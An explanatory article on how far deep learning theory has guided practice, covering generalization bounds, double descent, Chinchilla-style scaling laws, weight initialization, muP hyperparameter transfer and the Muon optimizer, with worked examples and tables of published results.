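C × ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding cost

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token, and the rounding cost is the loss added by storing the weights less precisely. C is the number of bits per weight times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens per parameter. With 3 bits per weight and the 20 tokens per parameter that the Chinchilla rule recommends, C is about 1/9. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the four terms are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1. They add up to about 1.8 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits).

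| Model | Bound | Measured | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network, 471,000 parameters, randomized (2017) | 16.1% | 3.4% | 50% |
| GPT-2 small, compressed (2023) | 12.12 bits | 10.53 bits | 15.62 bits |
| GPT-2 small, ordinary (2023) | 70.76 bits | 4.35 bits | 15.62 bits |
| Typical language model (2025) | 3.8 nats | about 2 nats (training loss) | 11 nats |

The claim in the paper's title rests on the terms that shrink as models grow. At a fixed precision these are Σ√C and the rounding term, which together make up only 0.13 of the 1.8 nats. C stays the same, so the larger terms do too. Finzi and colleagues also argue that C should fall as models grow. The information a model absorbs can't greatly exceed the area between its falling loss curve and its final loss, and in the models they tested this area grew only as the square root of the number of parameters. Bounds calculated this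 way were looser at the sizes tested but improved steadily with scale. The argument takes the shape of the loss curve from experiments, so it doesn't explain that shape.

### Double descent

In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. The error peaks at about the size where the model can only just fit all its training data.

Linear regression is enough to produce the effect. Suppose there are 100 training examples with some random noise in their answers, and a model that predicts by weighting *p* features, each an independent random number from a bell curve. When *p* is below 100, the model takes the best fit. Above 100, many settings of the weights fit perfectly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. The average error that the noise causes on new examples is then

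- *p* / (99 − *p*) times the noise variance, if *p* is below 99
- 100 / (*p* − 101) times the noise variance, if *p* is above 101

| Features | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

With 100 features, exactly one setting of the weights fits the data, noise included, and those weights are often enormous. With 1,000, the model can spread the noise over many small weights, where it does little harm to new predictions. But the model also spreads out part of the real pattern, which adds error. The total error falls a second time only if this added error is small enough, for example because the extra features carry useful information.

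Generalization bounds did not predict this second descent. Bounds based on the richness of the class only get looser as a model grows. Calculations of typical behavior did better. By about 1990, physicists had used them to show that the error of simple linear networks peaks when the number of examples matches the number of parameters, but few people in machine learning noticed. After Belkin and colleagues drew attention to double descent in the late 2010s, theorists quickly worked out formulas for linear models like the one above.

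The formulas favor avoiding models that are just large enough to fit their training data perfectly, or penalizing large weights, which flattens the peak in test error. Developers of large language models rarely need this advice. They train with 20 tokens per parameter and use most of the text only once, so their models never get close to a perfect fit.

### Is there anything left to explain?

Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University, a coauthor of the language-model bounds above, argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that double descent and the other famous puzzles were never very mysterious. He attributes the confusion to a belief that a model must be kept small to generalize. He says a designer can instead allow every solution and build in a preference for simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias.

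His main example is a polynomial, *w*₀ + *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x*² and so on up to a high power. Training minimizes

error on the data + Σ γ^*j* × *w*ⱼ², with γ greater than 1

so each higher power costs more to use. If the data lie on a straight line, the result is nearly a straight line, though the model has many more coefficients than it needs. If the data are pure noise, the same model can fit them perfectly. In Wilson's tests, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized 15th-order polynomial, on simple and complicated problems and with any amount of data. He also reproduced the results on noisy CIFAR-10 labels with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that isn't a neural network. The bounds based on description length already allow for all this, and versions of them are decades old. Hence his conclusion that "understanding deep learning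 does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did".

Wilson is right that a model can fit noise and still generalize well, and that neural networks are not unique in this. His examples do less to explain why networks prefer simple solutions. He built that preference into the polynomial by hand, but nobody deliberately built one into the transformer. Someone has to train and compress a network before the bounds can show that it is compressible. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". Wilson also lists other features of deep learning that he still considers distinctive, including how networks learn their own representations of data.

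In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that there is little evidence that many of the prominent puzzles in deep learning occur in real applications, so inventing a special explanation for each is an inefficient way to advance the field. They still see value in the puzzles as test cases for broader theories. Double descent, for example, matters little to someone training a language model, but it disproved a theory in which error can only rise once a model passes a certain size.

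### Certifying, explaining and choosing

One possible use of these bounds is to certify that a model's error is below some level. The bounds are valid for this, but a test set gives a tighter guarantee. With the 10,000 test images that Dziugaite and Roy had, the simplest statistical guarantee was half a percentage point above the measured error, whereas their PAC-Bayes bounds were at least 12 points above it. A bound that needs only training data could be useful where examples are too scarce to hold any back, as in some medical studies, but most developers of large networks can easily set aside a test set.

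The newer bounds explain generalization better than VC dimension does, because they connect it to a property that networks trained on real data have and networks trained on noise lack. Zhang and Louis doubt that the tightest bounds capture its cause. When they analyzed a leading compression bound for images, they found that much of the bound's numerical value came from the compressed network's training error, which was large and close to its test error. The bound's complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data, or between handwritten digits and the much harder CIFAR-10. A bound can therefore be close to the true error mainly because compression has made the network less accurate.

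Newer generalization theory has a poor record of helping researchers choose between designs. The bounds were higher for the larger and better Llama models, and Finzi and colleagues think that a short formula sensitive enough to separate similar architectures is "likely impossible". The best counterexample is probably sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020 and partly justified with a PAC-Bayes bound. At each step the computer moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the slopes there, and then uses them to update the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation per step, but it typically improves accuracy. It is less clear how much the bound contributed, because researchers had suspected since the 1990s that flat regions of the loss surface generalize better, and later work has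 questioned whether flatness is why the method helps.

Zhang and Louis favor a bound that theorists can calculate without training the network. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the whole training set. If that probability is *e*^(−1,000) for 10,000 examples, the bound on the error is roughly 1 − *e*^(−0.1), or 10%. In their experiments with simplified two-category data, the bound was fairly close to the true error, ranked three image collections correctly by difficulty, and followed how error fell with more data. But it is the same for every optimizer and learning rate, and the standard calculation treats the network as infinitely wide, which leaves out the learning of new features.

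Even a perfect bound of this kind would be of limited use to a language model developer. When a model trains on most of its text only once, the gap between its training loss and its loss on new text is very small. Designs differ mainly in how low the training loss gets, which a generalization bound does not predict.

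## Why do engineers forecast with fitted curves and not theorems?

A developer planning a large language model can usually afford to train it only once, so the model's size and the amount of training text have to be right the first time. Scaling laws help engineers make this choice, while generalization bounds don't. Engineers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the planned size.

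### Dividing a budget between size and text

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) gave the most widely used formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the "Chinchilla" study:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited text. A and B set how large these losses are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink. The three-part shape comes from statistical theory, where it is a standard way of dividing up error, but the five constants came from more than 400 training runs.

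Training takes about C = 6ND operations. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and calculating the slopes takes about twice as many operations again. With C fixed, a larger model leaves less compute for text. The loss is lowest where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute.

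In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) put the constants at E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With a budget of 5.88 × 10²³ operations, three ways of dividing the compute give these forecasts, in nats per token:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from size | Loss from text | Total with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 4.9 trillion | 0.126 | 0.048 | 1.99 |
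| 73 billion | 1.34 trillion | 0.080 | 0.076 | 1.97 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.99 |

The best choice is 73 billion parameters, with about 18 tokens for each. The difference in loss is only 0.02 nats, but on the same curve, a developer who trained the 280-billion-parameter model could have reached that model's loss with a little over half the compute by choosing the best size.

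### Two answers to the same question

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had already worked out how to divide a budget in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss fell smoothly as models, data sets and compute grew, with some trends holding over more than seven powers of ten. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. But their advice on dividing the compute was very different from Hoffmann's:

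| | Best model size | Best amount of text | With 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 155 times the size, 6.5 times the text |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 32 times the size, 32 times the text |

Developers followed the first rule for two years, building ever larger models and training most of them on about 300 billion tokens. One of these was Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on more than four times the text, would do better for the same compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The product 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion gives the 5.88 × 10²³ operations in the example above.

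Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher answered 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, and it took much less compute to run. Some of the improvement may have come from its newer optimizer and slightly different way of cutting text into tokens. Hoffmann's group also had only these two comparable runs at that scale, but later studies have supported the new rule.

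Kaplan's exponent was too high for mundane reasons. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the old result and then removed its errors one by one, using more than 900 training runs:

| Change to the experiment | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method reproduced | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the final layer | 0.71 |
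| Shorten the learning-rate warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.50 |

The final layer accounts for up to 90% of the computation in the smallest models but only about 10% in the larger ones, so leaving it out distorted the trend. The warmup, the period at the start when the learning rate rises, was so long that small models needed extra text to get through it. The decay of the learning rate later in training mattered little, although Hoffmann's group had blamed it.

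Theory could have saved Porian's group some work in the last step. They first kept Adam's β₂ at 0.95, got poor results with small batches, and then tried higher values. A theoretical study had already shown that Adam needs a high β₂ when batches are small.

### Mistakes in the correction

Hoffmann's study also contained a fitting error. For Gopher's compute budget, two of its three methods gave an optimal size of about 70 billion parameters, but the third, a fitted formula, gave 40 billion. Besiroglu's group recovered the results of 240 runs from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the new one implied about 20, matching the other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

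Hoffmann's group averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting software stop too early. The published range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 also introduced an error, changing the text term by about 13% for a typical data set.

Engineers still commonly train models of several sizes with the same compute and fit a parabola to their losses. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that this method gives biased answers even on artificial data with no noise. They estimate that the bias wasted about $1.4 million of compute for Meta's Llama 3, or 6.5% of its training budget. That loss is modest for a run of that size, which may explain why developers tolerate imperfect curves.

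### How a laboratory uses the curves now

Laboratories now use fitted curves to decide between designs as well as to set a model's size. *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from Microsoft AI (2026), describes a "scaling ladder" of models with the same proportions, from 365 million active parameters to about 36 billion. Active parameters are the ones that a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. To test an idea, the engineers train several sizes with and without it, fit

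loss = A × C^(−α) + E

to the baseline models, and use it to calculate the new version's compute-equivalent gain. They want results at several sizes because the benefits of new designs often fade as compute grows.

In one test, engineers put mixture-of-experts layers throughout the network instead of in every other layer. One version had a gain of 1.03 measured by operations, but only 0.82 measured by training time. They kept the alternating design because of these results, without using any theorem about learning.

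The company also deliberately departed from Chinchilla's ratio, training the final model on 30 trillion tokens, or about 865 per active parameter. Hoffmann's formula minimizes only training compute, but a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run, which matters once it has many users.

### Where the curves fail

A curve that fits small runs well can still predict large ones badly. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to 81 of the 88 runs in Delphi, a series from an open research project called Marin, and used it to predict the loss of the other seven. The largest of these used 333 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The predictions were off by 0.149 nats on average. That is a serious error, since choosing a model four times too large raised the loss by only 0.02 nats in the example above.

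The Delphi team's own forecast was off by only 0.018 nats, so a careful team can do much better than the plain formula. The researchers reduced the error to 0.009 nats by using a neural network to predict the formula's errors. Particle physicists have also made accurate forecasts. In *Predict before you train* (2026), they fitted a curve to small models and predicted the losses of five later models to within 0.66%.

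Kaplan's group expected its curves to stop holding at some point. Its rule increased the amount of text so slowly with compute that the predicted loss would eventually fall below what that much text could support. The group calculated that this would happen at around 10²⁴ operations and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and speculated that transformers might reach their best possible performance there. Developers have since passed that amount of compute and kept improving their models. The contradiction probably came from the rule, which gave large models too little text.

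The constants also depend on the data, so a curve fitted to one collection of text may not hold for another. Even the best ratio of tokens to parameters varies with the data, and one group found that it is lower for higher-quality text.

The curves forecast loss, but users care about what a model can do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined published results and found that task performance usually followed no predictable law. Scores sometimes jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse with scale. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. But it also reports that models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same data. Engineers can therefore trust loss more when comparing architectures than when comparing training datasets.

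### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss can't predict how much a model will gain from reinforcement learning, so developers need a separate curve for that stage. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They measured the share of mathematics problems that a model solved and fitted

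score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B sets how steeply the score rises. If B is 1, the model has made three quarters of the gain at three times C_mid.

The researchers chose this curve because it gave steadier fits than a power law, not because anyone had derived it. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the score up to 100,000. The fits also showed which changes raise the ceiling on the score and which only help a model reach it sooner. Using more precise arithmetic in the final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while several popular adjustments mainly affected how quickly the model reached it. Some methods that led in short runs fell behind in long ones.

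Their forecast covered only a doubling of compute, whereas Delphi's covered a factor of 333. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a curve with a ceiling and one that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute both fit its measurements well. The difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to spend a hundred times as much, but the measurements aren't enough to determine which curve is right. A theory that predicted the curve's shape would be valuable.

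### Deriving the exponent from language

Kaplan's group compared its scaling laws to the laws of thermodynamics and hoped that someone would find the "statistical mechanics" that explains them. Most attempts have started from the data. A few of the patterns in text are common and most are rare. If a model learns the common ones first, its loss can fall as a power law whose exponent depends on how quickly the patterns become rarer.

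In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derived an exponent for real text from two measurements. The first is how much easier the next token becomes to predict with more of the preceding text. With *n* preceding tokens, the uncertainty exceeds its final level by an amount proportional to *n*^(−γ). The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance *n* between them, which they describe by *n*^(−β). This β is unrelated to the one in Hoffmann's formula.

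A model can learn a link only if the link stands out from chance. In a text of D tokens, chance variations in the counts have a size of about 1/√D, so the model can detect links up to the distance where *n*^(−β) equals 1/√D, or *n* = D^(1/(2β)). Suppose that the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance. Its remaining excess loss then comes from what lies beyond:

excess loss ∝ *n*^(−γ) = D^(−γ/(2β))

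For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, so the predicted exponent was 0.185. With ten times as much text, the useful distance should grow about 3.7-fold and the excess loss fall by 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. When the researchers trained small transformers on increasing amounts of each text, the losses fell at rates consistent with both predictions.

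This is an advance, because nobody adjusted the formula to fit the curve it predicts. But the researchers had to train models to estimate γ, since counting long sequences of words directly is impractical. In their experiments the useful distance reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models handle texts thousands of times longer. The theory also applies only when text, rather than model size or compute, is the limiting factor.

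### A rival theory, and what engineers have used

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that the exponents hardly depend on the data. On this account, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time because of softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Limited width adds an error proportional to 1/width, because the network has to store more features than it has dimensions. Limited depth adds an error proportional to 1/depth, because the layers average out one another's errors. In a network of the best shape, width and depth grow in proportion, and the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of either, so the loss due to limited size falls as N^(−1/3).

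Besiroglu's corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, are close to one third. Liu and Gore also found good agreement with two other families of models, but in each case the runs already existed, so they were explaining known curves, not forecasting new ones. Their exponent for data is also about twice those that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and measured. The two theories may describe different situations, one limited by the amount of text and the other by the number of training steps. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) complicates both theories. It reports that models trained on random walks show power laws almost as clean as those for language, even though the random-walk data had no obvious power law.

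If Liu and Gore are right, the two exponents in Hoffmann's formula are equal, and model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. In 2020, that result would have contradicted Kaplan's rule and might have kept developers from building oversized models for two years. By 2026, it confirmed what they were already doing. The theory also gives a best ratio of width to depth, about 64 for the Chinchilla models, but established models were already near it, and any ratio from 20 to 180 raises reducible loss by less than 5%. Engineers still have to run experiments to find the constants A and B, and those experiments also give them the exponents.

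None of these theories of exponents appears to have changed how anyone trained a large model. Theory has come closer to practice with the learning rate. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) at Meta use a result from convex optimization, the mathematics of losses shaped like a single bowl. The result is that the best peak learning rate for a run of T steps is proportional to 1/√T, so a run four times as long should have half the peak learning rate. When they followed this rule, models of different sizes had loss curves of nearly the same shape after rescaling. From runs with up to 4.2 billion parameters, they predicted the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%.

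The proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks don't have, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the rule will work for them. Bu and colleagues rely on experiments as evidence that it does, and they report that Microsoft AI has verified the rule on models with up to 2.8 trillion parameters.

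## When has a calculation told engineers how to train a network?

Theorists have helped engineers most with questions of scale, such as how large a network's initial random weights should be and how much each layer's weights should change in one training step. These questions concern the size of the numbers passing through a network, which people can often work out on paper before training. Error on new data, the subject of generalization theory, is much harder to calculate.

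### How large the first weights should be

The 1998 rule for initial weights, which gave the digit network weights of about 1/28, is to give a neuron with *n* inputs random weights whose variance (average squared size) is 1/*n*. The rule leaves out the curve that each neuron applies to its sum. This matters little in a network with three layers, but by 2014 engineers were building image networks with 19. Most engineers used the same typical weight size, such as 0.01, in every layer. The VGG team at Oxford had trouble training its deeper networks this way, so it trained a shallower network first and used that network's weights to start the deeper ones, which took extra time.

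He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, calculated a better size for networks of ReLU neurons. Let *y* be a neuron's sum and *x* one of its *n* inputs. If the weights are independent and average zero, the cross terms cancel on average, and

average of *y*² = *n* × variance of the weights × average of *x*²

Each *x* has come through a ReLU in the layer before. The sums entering that ReLU were as likely to be negative as positive, so replacing the negative ones with zero halved their average square. From one layer to the next, the mean squared signal is therefore multiplied by

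½ × *n* × variance of the weights

With a variance of 1/*n*, this factor is ½. Over 30 layers the mean squared signal shrinks by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion, and the typical signal by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. The slopes shrink in the same way as they pass back through the layers, so the early layers have almost nothing to learn from. With a variance of 2/*n*, the factor is 1 and the signal keeps its size at any depth.

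The researchers compared the two variances on ImageNet. In a 14-layer network the choice hardly mattered, with error rates of 33.90% for 1/*n* and 33.82% for 2/*n*. A 22-layer network trained either way, though it started improving sooner with 2/*n*. At 30 layers, training stalled completely with 1/*n* and worked with 2/*n*. The calculation was right about the problem, but nobody could have used it to predict the depth at which training would fail.

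However, the 30-layer network had an error rate of 38.56%, clearly worse than the 14-layer network's. Such depth only began to help in December 2015, when the same researchers introduced residual connections, which they had not derived from a calculation like this one. More immediately, the calculation let them train 19- and 22-layer networks from scratch. Their 19-layer ReLU network left the right label out of its top five guesses for 6.51% of images, against 7.1% for the best earlier single network, and they credited most of that gain to skipping the shallow first stage.

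Engineers may not have needed the formula. For a 10-layer VGG network, it gives typical weights of 0.059 in the early layers and 0.021 in the late ones. The fixed value of 0.01 weakened the slopes about 17,000-fold, according to He and colleagues. By the same arithmetic, a fixed value of 0.03 would have kept them within about 16% of the intended size, so someone trying a few values could have solved the problem for that network. But the formula also covers new cases without new experiments. For example, if a neuron multiplies negative sums by *a* instead of replacing them with zero, the weights' variance should be 2/((1 + *a*²)*n*). Batch normalization, which appeared the same month, made the weights' exact starting size less important by resetting the signal's size in every layer.

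### Why wide networks need different learning rates

A network's signals can start at the right size and still become too large after one training step. When weights are random, their contributions partly cancel, so a sum of *n* terms grows only as √*n*. But gradient descent adjusts all of a neuron's weights to push its output in the same direction, so the combined effect of these changes grows in proportion to *n*.

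The problem appears even in a network with one input *x*, *n* linear hidden neurons, and one output. Neuron *i* multiplies *x* by a weight Uᵢ, and the output layer multiplies the result by Vᵢ, so the output is *x* × ΣVᵢUᵢ. Under the standard rule, the U's start with a typical size of 1 and the V's with 1/√*n*. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds θUᵢ to each Vᵢ and θVᵢ to each Uᵢ, where θ depends on the error. The new output contains the term *x* × θ × ΣUᵢ². Squares can't cancel, so the sum is about *n*, and the term is about 256θ*x* at width 256 and 4,096θ*x* at width 4,096.

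Dividing the learning rate by *n* would stop the explosion, but each Uᵢ would then change by only θVᵢ/*n*, which is negligible in a wide network. The hidden neurons would keep their random starting values, and only the output weights would learn. Maximal update parameterization, or muP, starts the V's at a typical size of 1/*n*, divides their learning rate by *n*, and multiplies the learning rate of the U's by *n*. The two main changes to the output are then (θ/*n*) × ΣUᵢ² and θ*n* × ΣVᵢ², each about θ at any width.

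In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) proved a general version of this by studying networks as their width goes to infinity. They used Tensor Programs, a method Yang had developed in earlier papers. In a very wide layer, the neurons' values behave almost like independent draws from a single distribution, even during training. A theorist can therefore follow that distribution through each multiplication, activation function and gradient step instead of following every neuron.

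Yang and Hu found that a stable network that learns at all must approach one of two limits. In the kernel limit, the features stay as they were at random initialization, and the network learns like a linear model on top of them. In the feature-learning limit, the features adapt to the data. The default setup in common software leads to the kernel limit, and its largest usable learning rate falls as 1/width. muP leads to the feature-learning limit, with every layer changing as much as it can without making the network unstable. They tested this by training networks to represent words as lists of numbers. In the kernel limit, the lists for American cities and states were essentially random, while in the feature-learning limit the cities separated from the states.

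### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Yang, Hu and several colleagues extended the rule to Adam in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) and used it to save money. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. If a hidden neuron has *n* inputs of typical size 1, one step can therefore change the sum of its weighted inputs by about *n* × learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.001, that is 0.256 for a width of 256 but 4.1 for a width of 4,096. The second network is 16 times as wide, so dividing its learning rate by 16 brings the change back to 0.256. The hidden-layer learning rate under Adam should therefore be proportional to 1/width.

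Other layers need different treatment. Going from width 256 to 4,096 calls for these changes:

| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, muP | Adam learning rate, standard | Adam learning rate, muP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Hidden | ÷ 16 | ÷ 16 | Same | ÷ 16 |
| Output | ÷ 16 | ÷ 256 | Same | ÷ 16 |

The input weights of a language model include its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would leave a wide model's embeddings almost untrained. This explains why a standard transformer of width 8,192, even at its best single learning rate, did worse than a muP version. muP also changes attention. The original transformer divides the dot product of a query and a key by the square root of the number of entries in each, which is right only while queries and keys are unrelated.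 Training makes them related, so the products of their entries stop canceling when summed, and muP therefore scales the divisor with the number of entries instead of its square root.

The researchers tried copying settings from small models to two well-known language models:

| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Loss, original settings | Loss, copied settings | Cost of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
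| BERT-large, 350 million parameters | 13 million | 1.731 | 1.683 | As much as training BERT-large once |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 40 million | 2.03 | 1.98 | 7% of the training cost |

When the researchers copied settings to BERT-large without muP, training diverged. The small GPT-3 model had a width of 256 and the large one had a width of 4,096.

The researchers acknowledge two flaws in the GPT-3 comparison. They accidentally gave the baseline a different way of encoding word order, and they trained the muP model with more precise arithmetic after running into numerical problems. The benchmark results were also mixed. A translation experiment provides cleaner evidence. The researchers gave both tuning methods the same compute and repeated the whole search 25 times. Copying settings from a quarter-width model gave a median score of 35.33, compared with 35.00 for tuning the full model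 directly. The gain in quality is small, but the method should save more compute as the target model grows, because the small model can stay the same size.

The theory covers only part of what engineers do with it. The researchers justified copying settings between networks of different widths, but they had only experiments to support copying across depth, batch size and training length. Settings that control overfitting, such as dropout and weight decay, do not carry over reliably. The researchers also could not explain why the best learning rate nearly settles by a width of about 256 while the loss keeps improving at much greater widths. The method is useful because of this difference. If both settled at the same width, there would be no reason to train the large model.

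### Did anyone need the theory, and who uses it?

The reviewer who withheld part of the credit for muP had a point, because simple algebra on the one-input toy network above already gives much of the rule. But that calculation is also theory, and theorists did it. For networks with one hidden layer, muP coincides with a setup that others had studied as the "mean-field" limit. The Tensor Programs proofs add some confidence that the rule holds for transformers and other architectures that no toy model resembles.

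Engineers also found part of the rule by measurement. OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model, from 2020, was 16 times as wide as the smallest and used a tenth of the smallest model's learning rate. In 2024 DeepSeek fitted a curve to the best learning rates of small models and extended it to larger ones. These methods give a usable learning rate for the whole network but don't show that different layers need different rates. Before muP, researchers did not agree on whether the best settings changed with size. Some retuned every model, while many others kept the settings fixed and assumed that they could fairly compare models of different sizes that way.

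The same reviewer reported from conversations with deep learning engineers that theories of this kind had not been useful for large language models. That is probably too sweeping. In 2025 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained its Falcon-H1 models with a version of muP that had extra tuned multipliers. When Meta announced Llama 4 that year, it described a method called MetaP, which sets initial weights and learning rates layer by layer, and reported that the settings carried over across width, depth, batch size and training length. Meta did not publish the details, but the description closely resembles muP. Most leading developers don't disclose how they choose these settings, so outsiders can't tell how common the method is. Simon and colleagues, who had every reason to list theory's successes in 2026, put hyperparameter transfer among a handful of practical contributions.

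muP still passes the test of driving an advance better than anything else in deep learning theory. The mathematics came first, it gave an instruction for every layer, and engineers had lived with the problem for years without finding the complete rule. The benefit is mainly cheaper tuning and more reliable scaling, and the measured improvements in loss were modest.

### Muon

A matrix of weights stretches its inputs more in some directions than in others. The amounts of stretching are its singular values, and the largest is its spectral norm. In 2023 Yang, Jamie Simon and Jeremy Bernstein restated muP as a condition on spectral norms, under which the weights and their updates keep the right size as layers widen. Bernstein then asked which update is best if the spectral norm is the right way to measure it.

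Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, answer it with a general recipe called steepest descent. Let G be the matrix of slopes and ΔW the change to the weights. The optimizer chooses the ΔW that minimizes

⟨G, ΔW⟩ + (λ/2) × ‖ΔW‖²

The first term is the predicted change in the loss, found by multiplying G and ΔW entry by entry and adding the products. The second term penalizes large moves, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting update depends on how we measure the size of a move. The usual measure, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, gives gradient descent. The spectral norm gives an orthogonalized update, which keeps the singular vectors of G but makes all the singular values equal.

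Suppose G has 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the size of the move is at most 1. Under the usual measure, moving in the second direction reduces how far the optimizer can move in the first, so the best move is almost entirely in the first direction and lowers the predicted loss by about 3.00. Under the spectral norm, only the larger of the two movements counts, so the optimizer can move by 1 in both directions and lower the predicted loss by 3.1.

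To justify the spectral norm, Bernstein and Newhouse proved that, for a linear model with squared error, the loss after an update is at most the old loss plus the predicted change plus a constant times the squared spectral norm of the update. Minimizing this upper bound gives the orthogonalized update. The proof resembles that of the classical guarantee for gradient descent but measures distance differently, and extending it to deep networks requires much more difficult mathematics. They arrived at the result by examining Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, and finding that it makes orthogonalized updates without its memory of past slopes.

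Muon applies this to the running average of recent slopes. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, reported an advantage over AdamW of more than 30% in the amount of data needed. The method set a NanoGPT speedrun record in October 2024, about two weeks after Bernstein and Newhouse's paper appeared. The two are connected, because Bernstein and Newhouse also helped develop Muon. They had sent Keller Jordan their paper, and Bernstein had been posting about steepest descent under the spectral norm for months.

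The paper even recommended a fast way to do the calculation, the Newton–Schulz iteration. Computing singular values exactly at every step would take too long. Instead, Muon scales the matrix down and performs a few matrix multiplications that have the effect of replacing each singular value *x* with

3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵

Over five rounds, a singular value that starts at 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and 0.71. The theory would require the values to settle at 1, but they never do. The developers chose the coefficients for speed, and found that any value from about 0.7 to 1.3 works equally well.

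The developers worked out much of the rest by trial and error. They found that averaging the slopes before orthogonalizing worked better than averaging them afterward. They also found that the output layer should keep using AdamW, which the theory did not predict. Such details may have decided whether the idea worked. David Carlson and colleagues had derived optimizers with orthogonalized updates in 2015. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried a close relative of Muon in 2022, but it performed worse than well-tuned SGD and few people noticed it. It took nine years for someone to combine the theory with the right details and a public test that other researchers trusted.

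### From the speedrun to large models

In 2024 Jordan did not know whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters trained on more than a trillion tokens. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, soon used it to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that Moonshot's engineers had to add weight decay and adjust the size of the updates for each matrix. According to METR, which evaluates AI systems, Moonshot's much larger Kimi K2 and another Chinese model, GLM-4.5, also used Muon. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, and it kept improving with larger batches while AdamW did not. PyTorch, a standard software library for training networks, now includes Muon and offers a way to scale its updates that comes from Bernstein's derivation.

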